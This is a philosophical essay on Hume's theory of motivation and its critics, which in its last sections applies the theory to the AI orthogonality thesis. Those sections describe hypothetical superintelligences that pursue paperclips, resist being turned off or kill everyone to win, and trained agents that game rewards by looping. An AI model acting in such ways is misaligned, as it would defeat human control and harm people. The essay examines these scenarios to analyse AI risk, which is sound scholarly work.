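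Smith accepts the belief-desire theory but rejects the Humean theory of reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully informed and had resolved the conflicts among their desires. He is optimistic that everyone would then want the same things. If Smith is right, the sensible knave may have a reason not to pad his insurance claim even though none of his current desires would stop him, and the belief-desire theory would still explain why he pads it.

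The difference matters in ethics. If an action is wrong for someone only when he has a reason not to do it, and his reasons depend on his desires, then whether it was wrong for Hitler to order genocide depends on what Hitler wanted. Most philosophers find that unacceptable. The belief-desire theory does not have this consequence, since it implies only that Hitler would not have stopped without some desire to stop. Richard Joyce doubts that people who begin with different desires would all end up wanting the same things, however well informed they were. If Joyce is right, Smith has not avoided the problem about Hitler, but his account of what moves people is unaffected.

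## Can a belief move someone who has no prior desire?

A belief can perhaps move someone who has no prior desire, but nobody has yet described a case that a follower of Hume could not also explain by an earlier desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) separates two claims that critics might reject. The first is the belief-desire theory, that every action requires a desire. The second is that reasoning can produce a new desire only from a desire the person already has. Thomas Nagel and John McDowell accept the first claim but reject the second. If they are right, reasoning can create the desire behind an action without starting from an earlier one, so Hume was wrong to call reason the slave of the passions.

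Other critics reject the belief-desire theory because people often do things they don't want to do. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* mentions getting out of bed and keeping burdensome promises. In *Desire as belief* (first published in 1988), Lewis (1999) imagines a philosophy department choosing between Neiss, an affable old friend of yours, and the disagreeable Meane, who is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that you do want to hire the best candidate, though without enthusiasm.

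Sinhababu adds that people often use "want" in a sense that excludes aversions. Suppose a lecturer has promised to return essays tomorrow and skips a party to mark them. He says he has to mark them, not that he wants to. But he feels anxious when he pictures facing his students without the essays, and he would feel relieved if they gave him another week. People typically feel anxiety and relief about things they are averse to, such as bee stings, so his feelings suggest an aversion to breaking his promise. This answers the objection that he has no relevant desire, but it does not show where the aversion came from. A rationalist could say he has the aversion because he believes breaking promises is wrong.

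### Desires that come from reasons

Nagel gave an argument of this kind in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Wiest (2007) notes in *Why Cannot My Beliefs Fit?* that the argument uses a distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires. Hunger is unmotivated, since it simply comes over people. A person acquires a motivated desire by recognising a reason for it.

Suppose a man who has just eaten breakfast packs sandwiches for a long walk because he will be hungry at noon. A Humean will say he must have a present desire for his future comfort. Nagel agrees that he has one, but thinks we can say so only because the prospect of hunger already moves him. The desire may result from his seeing a reason to pack sandwiches, so he need not have had it beforehand.

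Nagel also tries to explain how the reason could move him. The man thinks of himself as someone who will exist at noon as well as now, and of the present as one time among others. If he will have a reason to eat at noon, he has a reason now to make sure he can. Nagel thinks someone who did not care about this would fail to treat his later self as himself. Nagel argues for altruism in a similar way, from each person's recognition that she is one person among others who are equally real.

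Nagel is right that even if a desire accompanies every action, motivation need not begin with that desire. But it need not begin with a belief either. Parfit's Proximus, who cares less about pains that are further off, could agree that he will be hungry at noon and still leave the sandwiches behind. Nagel might say that Proximus does not fully grasp that the hunger will be his own. But unless Proximus shows this in some other way, such as by making mistakes about what will happen to him, Nagel has only redescribed Proximus's indifference. Hume can say that the two men hold the same belief and that one has a stronger appetite for future good.

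### Seeing that someone needs help

McDowell makes a similar claim about virtue. He holds that virtuous people recognise moral reasons through a perceptual capacity that does not include desire, a view Sinhababu (2016) argues against in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*. Suppose a woman at a party notices guests teasing a shy newcomer and goes over to help. For McDowell, the way she sees the situation is enough to explain why she helps. We can add that she wanted to help, but we say this because she saw the situation that way and acted on it.

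An obvious reply is that a bully could notice the newcomer's distress just as accurately and enjoy it. McDowell would answer that the bully does not see everything the woman sees, because he does not see the distress as calling for help. The dispute is then about whether seeing it that way is a perception. If the bully can predict how the newcomer will feel, what would comfort her, and even what a kind person would do, he seems to lack concern, not information. McDowell can fairly object that this test counts as information only what an unconcerned person could detect, but he still has to give some reason to think that the woman has detected something more and is not simply concerned.

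McDowell also thinks that a virtuous person does not weigh duty against pleasure. The woman may have left an amusing conversation, but while the newcomer needs help, the amusement gives her no reason to stay, because her perception of what she should do "silences" it. This seems to count against the Humean, who usually thinks of deliberation as weighing stronger desires against weaker ones.

Sinhababu explains a similar case, from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, without appealing to any special perception. The head of a philosophy department sets his own interests aside when he makes official decisions. He might like to hire a friend, but he does not weigh this against the good of the department. Sinhababu suggests that the department head has a strong aversion to basing these decisions on his own interests, and knows that this aversion will stop him. Hiring the friend therefore looks unavailable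 to him, and people don't weigh options they know they cannot take. The woman at the party may ignore the amusing conversation for the same reason.

### States that are both beliefs and desires

Some philosophers say a single state can be both a belief and a desire. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires". According to PhilPapers, besire theorists think some beliefs, especially moral ones, have both directions of fit. If they are right, a woman who thinks she ought to return an umbrella needs no separate desire to return it.

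Critics reply that the belief and the motivation can exist separately, as they seem to in depression. Suppose a father visits his daughter every Sunday because he thinks he ought to. He becomes severely depressed and no longer feels moved to go, although he still thinks he ought to. If his judgement had been a single state, he could not have lost the motivation and kept the belief.

Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, answers that arguments from depression need a general assumption about motivational states, and that this assumption would also count against treating desires as motivational. The father may still want his daughter's company and be unable to get out of bed. His inactivity shows that his belief was never a motive only if it shows the same about his desire.

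Jonathan Dancy, in *Moral Reasons* (1993), allows that a belief may move someone by itself on one occasion and not on another, as a match may light a fire on a still day but not in a gale. So depressed people who keep their moral beliefs but lose the motivation to act on them refute only the theory that a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, moves people whenever they have it. But Dancy's view also loses much of the appeal of besires, because a moral belief no longer guarantees any motivation.

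In *Practical Reality* (2000), Dancy argued that the reasons people act on are not states of mind. On his view, a woman takes her umbrella because it is raining, not because she believes that it is. She would explain it the same way, and a Humean can agree that the rain is her reason. But the Humean would still ask why the rain moves her to take an umbrella when it does not move her son, and the answer has to mention some difference between the two of them.

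### Korsgaard's challenge to the premise

Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) questions whether Hume may use his claim about motivation as an independent premise. According to Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, she distinguishes two doubts. Content scepticism is doubt about whether reason can tell people what to choose, beyond finding the means to ends they already have. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason can move them. She argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism. Her argument goes roughly like this:

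1. A consideration is a reason for action only if it can move people in so far as they are rational.
2. People are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness can prevent a reason from moving them.
3. So if a consideration does not move someone, it may still be a reason, and she may be irrational.
4. If pure reason tells people what to do, it will move them in so far as they are rational.
5. So nobody can show that reason is unable to move people without first showing that it does not tell them what to do.

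Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant, who thought pure reason is practical, meaning it can determine the will without depending on any inclination. She compares practical reasons with proofs. An exhausted student may follow every step of a sound proof and still not believe the conclusion. Nobody infers from this that proofs cannot convince people, or looks for a special mechanism that connects proofs with belief in rational people.

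Russell thinks the comparison breaks down because a practical reason has to set a body in motion, whereas belief involves no movement. He compares Korsgaard to someone who claims that there are cold flames which set things alight. Ordinary flames do this because they are hot. When asked how cold flames do it, the person says only that flames must ignite anything flammable, and that whatever fails to ignite is not flammable. Russell finds Korsgaard's answer equally evasive. She explains what goes wrong when reason fails to move someone, but when it succeeds she says only that the person is rational.

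Russell also accuses her of begging the question. If reasons must by definition be able to move rational people, then any pure practical reasons that exist will be able to move them. But the sceptic doubts that anything could meet this definition without the help of a desire.

This objection is stronger than the demand for a mechanism. Hume does not explain how a desire moves an arm either, and his theory of causation does not require him to. His advantage is that everyone knows that desires such as hunger move people, while Kantians cannot point to an equally uncontroversial case of pure reason doing so.

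Hume's argument is partly open to Korsgaard's challenge. The first step of the inertness argument excludes reasoning that ends in a conclusion about what to do, so Hume's view of motivation rests partly on a view about what reason can require. He could appeal to experience alone, citing people who fully understand what they ought to do but feel no inclination to do it, but Korsgaard can reply that these people may be irrational. Hume would need to find unmoved people who were rational by some independent test, and he only stipulates that his sensible knave is such a person.

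Korsgaard's point helps Kant more than it helps Clarke, who had compared moral truths with arithmetic. Kantians think that some requirements come from reason itself, and Hume must first argue that none do before he can use against them the premise that reason alone never motivates. Korsgaard also challenged the idea that Humeans can claim a special connection between reasons and motivation. Hubin (1999), in *What's special about humeanism*, replies that they can, though both critics and defenders have sometimes misunderstood the connection.

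### Lewis's theorem

Lewis used decision theory to attack the view that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He called this the desire-as-belief thesis. If we measure both on a scale from 0 to 1, it says:

value of A = probability that A is good

If you are 70 per cent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, the value you give to Meane getting it should be 0.7. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set out the simplest of Lewis's arguments against the thesis:

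1. Whatever a rational person has learned, the value she gives to A equals her probability that A is good.
2. Learning that A is true does not change the value she gives to A.
3. When she learns that A is true, her new probability that A is good is the one she previously gave it on the supposition that A is true.
4. So her probability that A is good must already equal her probability that A is good given A. In other words, "A" and "A is good" must be independent.
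5. They must stay independent whatever else she learns.

The last requirement is impossible to meet. Suppose you think it 50 per cent likely that Meane will get the job, and 50 per cent likely that this would be good, and you treat the two as independent. There are then four equally likely possibilities. A trustworthy colleague tells you that at least one of the two statements is true, but not which. This rules out only the possibility that both are false, and leaves three that are equally likely:

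- Meane gets the job, and this is good.
- Meane gets the job, and this is not good.
- Meane does not get the job, but it would have been good.

Hiring Meane is good in two of the three cases, so the probability that it is good is now 2/3. But Meane gets the job in only two of the cases, and hiring Meane is good in one of those, so the probability that it is good given that Meane gets the job is still 1/2. Whether hiring Meane is good is therefore no longer independent of whether Meane gets the job, and the value you give to hiring Meane would have to be both 2/3 and 1/2.

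Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that saying value and probability are only nearly equal, or merely proportional, would not help, because Lewis's method can make either number much larger than the other.

### Ways round the theorem

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of a statement measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Suppose a patient thinks surviving an operation would be 100 units better than dying, and that news which tells her nothing is worth 0. If her chance of survival is 50 per cent, the news that she will survive is worth 50. If the chance is 99 per cent, that news is worth only 1, while the news that she will die is worth −99. Once she is certain that she will survive, hearing it again is worth nothing. Learning that something is true therefore changes its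 value, and Lewis's argument fails.

Lewis defended step 2 by saying that a fully described possibility includes the facts about what is good in it, so changing one's opinions cannot change the possibility's value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this defense requires possibilities that include statements about their own goodness, and that Lewis's opponents need not accept that such possibilities exist.

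But they think the desire-as-belief thesis is false anyway, for a simpler reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann, and equally sure about Bob, so under the thesis, saving either of them has a value of 0.95. You also think that saving both would be about twice as good as saving one, so its value should be about 1.9. But the thesis equates this value with a probability, which cannot be greater than 1.

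Goodness seems to come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness, and argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. Suppose you think a holiday is equally likely to be good to degree 10 or to degree 4. Its expected goodness is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 4) = 7, so you should desire it to degree 7. Broome says this view is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, disagrees, at least if we accept three other conditions he considers reasonable. Bradley and Stefánsson think the view is consistent as long as the content of statements about value is not fixed.

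Hájek and Pettit avoid the theorem in a similar way. On some theories, the meaning of "good" depends on the speaker's state of mind. If so, new evidence can change both the meaning of "A is good" and its probability, so the strength of the speaker's desire for A can always equal the strength of her belief that A is good. Lewis had considered this reply and thought it too easy, because we would have no reason to call the resulting belief a belief that A is objectively good. Clarke, who thought that what is fit is fit for everyone, would have agreed with Lewis.

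*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) offers three other ways to answer the theorem. An opponent can adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than by what it is evidence for. He can also say that the theorem applies only to impossibly ideal reasoners, or deny that decision theory can express his view. Adopting causal decision theory does not save the simple thesis from the example of Ann and Bob, because that example does not depend on which version of decision theory we use. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that one of Lewis's assumptions is false by Lewis's own principles.

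Even if the theorem were sound, it would threaten only views on which the strength of a rational person's desire for something matches the strength of her belief that it is good. Nagel's argument about future needs does not require this. The man with the sandwiches could acquire a desire by recognising a reason, and the strength of that desire could depend on his mood. McDowell does not have to assign numbers to what a kind woman sees at a party, either.

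It is unclear whether the desire-as-belief thesis is anti-Humean. Hájek and Pettit say it is, because Hume denied any necessary connection between beliefs and desires, even in a perfectly rational person. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the thesis concerns what rationality requires, not what desires consist of or what produces them. Smith, for example, could accept that rational people's desires match their beliefs about what is good and still hold that the two are separate states, both needed for action.

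### Sinhababu's defence

Sinhababu argues that Humeans can explain the supposed counterexamples better than their critics can. In the most detailed counterexample, from Stephen Darwall, Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, vaguely aware that poverty exists. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from lung disease and low wages, and whose employers break the law to keep unions out. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets in support of a boycott. Darwall thinks that her awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, and that she need not have had any earlier desire to relieve suffering.

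Sinhababu takes Roberta's shock at the film as evidence that she had a relevant desire before seeing it. People feel dismay when they learn that something they care about is going worse than they thought. If she already wanted other people not to suffer, the film would naturally have upset her.

Darwall objects that someone with a desire to relieve suffering would have looked for ways to satisfy it, and Roberta had not. Sinhababu replies that he strongly wants his mother to be safe, but most days he does not think about her safety because he has no reason to believe she is in danger. Roberta's upbringing had likewise given her little reason to think about suffering. Darwall also says that she need not have seen the film as an opportunity to satisfy a desire. Sinhababu agrees, but says this is because people like her want suffering to end, whoever ends it, so learning about more of it is bad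 news.

Sinhababu then imagines a man called Pinkerton, who watches the same film and pictures the workers' lives just as vividly. Pinkerton despises working-class people and enjoys seeing them humiliated, so he looks for a summer job helping the employers break the union. He has learned the same facts as Roberta, and Sinhababu concludes that their different reactions come from their different desires.

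Darwall could reply that Roberta had a sensitivity to suffering that Pinkerton lacked, and that a sensitivity is not a desire. Pigden said something similar about the man who starts to want beer when he hears there is some in the fridge. Sinhababu answers that desires do more than move people to act. They also direct attention, cause pleasure and displeasure, and grow stronger when people have vivid images of what they want. If Roberta's sensitivity does all of this, there is little reason to deny that it is a desire. This account is better than defining a desire as whatever motivates, because a state could motivate someone without having these other effects.

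But these effects all appear after Roberta has seen the film, so they do not show that she had the desire beforehand. Her belief that employers were mistreating the workers might have caused both her dismay and a new desire to help. Sinhababu admits that this explanation can look as good as his if we consider only her case. He prefers his own because it is simpler overall. Everybody accepts that desires such as hunger, thirst and lust move people, and nobody has found an equally clear case in which reasoning creates a desire without drawing on an existing one. We should not add a second kind of process if the familiar kind can explain everything.

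This is persuasive in Roberta's case, because most people who react as she did would have shown some concern for others earlier, perhaps by comforting a friend who was hurt. It is less persuasive for someone who seems to act from an abstract principle, because the Humean may have no evidence of the desire apart from the action itself, as with some of Hume's calm passions.

Smith's solution to his puzzle about moral judgement lets a belief give rise to a new desire, so Sinhababu's position rules it out too. Sinhababu's *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018) proposes an account of moral judgement that explains moral concepts through feelings such as guilt and admiration.

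### What would count as a counterexample?

Sinhababu defends his theory as a truth about human beings, not about every possible agent, so psychological evidence could refute it. Some medical evidence shows that desires do not simply follow beliefs about what is good. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease. Of those taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine, 17 per cent had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The study compared patients at a single time, so it could not by itself prove that the drugs caused these problems. But a patient can gamble compulsively while believing that it is ruining him, which is hard to reconcile with the view that desires just are beliefs about the good. Nagel can accept this, because his view requires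 only that some desires come from recognising reasons.

A counterexample to Sinhababu would be someone who acquired a new motive by reasoning, although careful tests beforehand had found no desire that could explain it. Suppose psychologists found people who showed no pity for strangers, would not help them even when it required no sacrifice, and felt no guilt about doing wrong. They could give half of these people an argument for helping strangers. If those who accepted the argument began to help, and the others did not, this would be good evidence that a belief had created a motive. The test for guilt matters because people who already wanted to do right might start helping only because the argument taught them that it was right. A Humean could still insist that the helpers had a hidden desire all along, but if that desire had never affected their feelings, attention or conduct, this would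 make the theory true by definition.

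## Why is Hume cited for the orthogonality thesis?

Writers on artificial intelligence cite Hume because his view of motivation answers an objection to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn what is right and therefore want to do it. If Hume is right that beliefs never motivate by themselves, the machine could learn every moral truth without wanting to act on any of them.

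### What the thesis says

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so a point on a graph can move along one without changing its position on the other.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is an end pursued for its own sake. He imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip machine might understand steel, factories and human psychology better than any person, and use all that knowledge to make paperclips.

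Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He says in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build.

Bostrom writes about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent than skill at planning. Parfit may be right that a man who doesn't care about agony he will suffer on future Tuesdays is irrational, but that man could still be an excellent planner, which is all Bostrom's thesis requires. Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger could be an excellent planner too.

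### What Hume's theory contributes

The objection that a superintelligence, a mind far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would have to be good has two steps:

1. It would acquire certain beliefs, such as the belief that it is wrong to kill people for the sake of paperclips.
2. These beliefs would necessarily motivate it.

Bostrom says Hume's theory undercuts this argument because it treats belief and motive as separate. Hume would also question the first step, because he thought moral distinctions begin with feelings. But a machine without feelings could still learn which acts people condemn, as Lo's Martian did, so the second step matters more.

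The belief-desire theory alone does not refute that step, because it leaves open where desires come from. If the belief that killing is wrong could create a desire not to kill, the machine would act on that desire, which is consistent with the theory. Bostrom needs the stronger claim that no belief produces a desire without the help of an earlier desire.

This means that some of the modern Humeans Bostrom cites don't clearly support his thesis. Smith expects fully rational agents to want the same things, so on his view a fully rational machine might well be moral. Bostrom could answer that a machine can plan brilliantly without being rational in Smith's sense. Sinhababu does defend the stronger claim, but only about human beings.

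### Knowing virtue and conforming to it

Hume comes closest to the thesis in Treatise 3.1.1.22, where he discusses all rational minds, not just human ones. He argues that even if every rational being perceived the eternal fitnesses that Clarke believed in, the fitnesses might not affect them all in the same way, since "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." The rationalists therefore have to prove a connection between the fitnesses and the will that is so necessary that it holds in every well-disposed mind, "tho' the difference betwixt these minds be in other respects immense and infinite".

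Hume gives two reasons why nobody can prove that a moral truth would move every mind that grasped it. The first is his earlier claim that, even in human beings, perceiving a relation never produces an action by itself. The second is his theory that people learn what causes what only from experience. If perceiving a moral truth makes a being act, the perception is a cause and the action is its effect, so nobody can tell just by thinking about the truth that it would have this effect on every mind.

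The second reason does not depend on the inertness argument. Suppose Hume was wrong about people, and the belief that someone needs help moves people to act without any earlier desire. This would be a fact about how humans are made, and a mind made differently might hold the same belief and do nothing. The orthogonality thesis requires only this possibility, so Hume's theory of causation may support it better than his theory of motivation does.

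But Hume gives the thesis only modest support. He argues that nobody can prove in advance that the connection holds in every mind, which does not show that some mind lacks it. He also says that we should never extend a causal influence beyond our experience. By that rule, inferring from human beings that an intelligent machine will be cruel is as rash as inferring that it will be kind.

A Kantian will also deny that seeing a reason and being moved by it are connected only as cause and effect. For Korsgaard, being moved by reasons is part of being rational. Hume's opponents could easily meet his condition by defining his "well-disposed mind" as one that is moved by moral truths. But the people who build a machine would still have to make sure that its mind was well disposed.

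### If Hume's theory is false

According to Bostrom, the thesis can draw support from Hume's theory but does not presuppose it. He gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if the theory were false:

- Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them.
- An agent could be as intelligent as you like without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
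- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and to make it pursue any given goal.

The first possibility requires a limit on how strongly a moral belief can motivate. Clarke would have denied that there is such a limit, if he really thought that knowing what is fit determines the will. If moral beliefs moved a machine only slightly, it would have a second, weaker goal besides paperclips, though this goal might never affect what it did.

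Bostrom develops the second possibility by supposing that objective moral facts exist and that anyone who fully understands them is moved by them. An agent might still plan faultlessly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them fully. A post called *the domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. How large a part depends on how much a planner needs to know about morality. A machine predicting a jury's verdict has to know what the jurors think is wrong, but not whether they are correct. It could therefore manage without knowing moral truths far more easily than without knowing physics. But a machine that surpassed people at every kind of inquiry would presumably surpass them at ethics too, and a critic could fairly call a failure to understand ethics a lack of intelligence.

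The third possibility is hard to assess until somebody describes such a system. Anything that predicts and plans seems to need states that work at least somewhat like beliefs.

### Building an agent with a given goal

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He calls the thesis analogous to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. But he sets aside the dispute over whether there are objective moral truths (moral realism), because experiments cannot currently settle it, and asks instead which motivations people could build into a machine.

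The answer is easy for some designs. If we gave the woman with the umbrella her son's utilities, she would leave it at home, but her forecast would be just as good. Armstrong points out that the thesis would be trivially true of a machine that kept its utilities separate from its beliefs in this way, because its programmers could swap one utility function for another. *Active Inference* (2026) describes another kind of artificial agent that stores its beliefs and preferences separately, and says this is in line with Humean and Davidsonian theories of action.

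These designs only show that engineers can build Hume's division into a machine. Brains and neural networks may not have this division, so Armstrong also looks for arguments that do not assume it. The best of them concerns what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone connected an Oracle to a program of ordinary human ability whose goal is to cover the Sahara with paperclips, the program could query the Oracle about each plan and choose the one that produces the most paperclips. Together, the two would make up a superintelligent agent with that goal.

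Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible therefore has to say that nobody could build an Oracle. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. If an Oracle were impossible, the agent would have to lose this ability whenever its goals changed to the wrong ones.

A rationalist could answer that an Oracle would understand what its answers were for and might refuse to give them. Armstrong assumes that it would keep answering, which is close to the point in dispute. But the rationalist must then claim that nobody could build an accurate forecaster of weather, markets and wars that did not also care about people, and it is difficult to see why that would be true.

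Armstrong also points out that a critic who says no efficient agent could have a certain goal must also say that a society that badly wanted to design such an agent would fail even with a million years to do it, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. People already use their intelligence for goals they don't share when someone holds a gun to their heads, and the threat does not make them less intelligent.

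His conclusions are more cautious than this list suggests. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because of goals such as becoming less efficient. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but do not prove it.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Hume was describing human nature, and his moral theory relies on sentiments that people share. He could deny that reason makes people care about one another and still expect nearly everyone to care, because people sympathise with each other. Bostrom is writing about possible minds, and he stresses that an artificial one need not care about anything that living creatures care about. For a mind without those shared sentiments, Hume's theory gives no reason to expect one ultimate end more than another.

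Neither Hume nor Bostrom shows that any particular machine will have bad goals. The thesis allows for a brilliant machine devoted to curing malaria as well as one devoted to making paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a modest version, that making a system very intelligent does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare and the objective moral good. Armstrong says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning to work on the goals directly. Many people may need the warning, since *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people tend to infer moral motives from a machine's intelligence.

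*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they learn by imitating human writing and pick up its implicit values along with its knowledge. Almost nothing in that writing, the paper argues, would make it seem reasonable to turn living tissue into paperclips. This may be true, but it concerns what one kind of training tends to produce. It does not show that the knowledge produces the values, just as a child who learns both kindness and arithmetic from a kind family does not become kind by learning arithmetic.

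Other kinds of training make a system's skill and its goal more independent of each other. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward its trainers specify. Developers also use it on commercial language models after the first stage of training. Dung says that a system can become excellent at getting more or less any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by going in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its designers intended. He leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

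Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that the capacities to respond to evidence and to morally relevant features may develop together. If so, it might be hard to remove one without damaging the other. This would make the thesis much less worrying but would not refute it, since an unlikely combination is still possible. Dung replies that a machine could be superb at moral reasoning and still not care about its conclusions. This is a good reply if Railton is talking only about reasoning, but if the two capacities include being moved to act, only evidence about how minds and machines learn could settle the matter.

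### Two kinds of intelligence

A common objection is that a single-minded superintelligence makes no sense. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who claimed that genuine intelligence rules out single-minded catastrophic goals. Part of their reasoning was that a system clever enough to destroy the world could also reason about ethics.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the most careful version of this objection. They say that the usual argument for existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out, has two premises:

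1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, while the first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Human intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning is not the point and let the child win. A machine that could never step back from its task like this would not be general enough to escape human control, but one that could might also ask whether its final goal was worth pursuing.

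Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that this program might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it should not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any other goal by the one it already has. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers caring about ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its present one.

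Häggström describes one exception. A powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a weaker, paperclip-maximizing machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. It promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the weaker machine obeys. The weaker machine then gives up its final goal for the sake of paperclips.

This reply largely answers the charge that the argument switches between two meanings of "intelligence". Foreseeing that someone may turn you off is ordinary reasoning about means and ends, and it could be enough to make a machine hard to control. The adult who lets the child win may also be reasoning about means and ends, since even before the game started she presumably wanted the child to have fun.

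Häggström assumes that an agent can judge a goal only by the goals it already has, and he admits that his reasoning here is somewhat circular. His assumption is very close to Hume's view. Burnet would have said that a mind can also judge a goal by a self-evident principle.

Müller and Cannon also consider a Humean way to repair the argument for risk, in which the machine sees that its goals are wrong but lacks the motivation to act differently. They object that it might then lack motivation altogether, and ask whether it would still be dangerous. This objection confuses moral motivation with motivation in general. Hume's sensible knave, for example, lacks moral motivation but has plenty of other motives.

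### Would moral truths move a superintelligence?

Hume's opponents can still argue that objective moral truths would move any mind that grasped them. The essay *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* links Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. It reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees one form of moral realism as the most substantive challenge to this view.

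Häggström points out that moral realism would undermine the orthogonality thesis only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truths and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if they did, people might not be safe. He cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that pleasure is the only good. If that were true, a superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and human brains do not produce it very efficiently.

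*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the realist objection that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. The paper gives people and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing, because nobody knows for certain what the objective values are or how to discover them. The claim also depends heavily on what "genuine moral agent" means. If it means an agent motivated by moral truths, the claim is easy to defend but does not tell us whether a superintelligence would be such an agent. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, lists working out what is right and intending to do it as separate conditions that an AI must meet to have an ethics of its own, and a machine might meet only the first.

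Someone might appeal to motivational internalism here, because it ties sincere moral judgement to motivation. Dung cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists in which about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. He adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer metaethicists hold both views than these figures suggest.

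Dung's main reply is that internalism is a claim about which judgements count as moral. It does not rule out a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everybody into paperclips without hesitating. It implies only that such a machine was not making a sincere moral judgement.

This rules out internalism as a safeguard, but Clarke and Price held a stronger view. They could say that a machine that was not moved by wrongness had failed to understand what it is, and that a superintelligence would understand it if anyone did. They would then have to say what the machine had failed to understand. If it could predict every moral verdict, give the reasons for each, and find mistakes in the work of moral philosophers, its continuing to make paperclips would be the only evidence that it had missed something.
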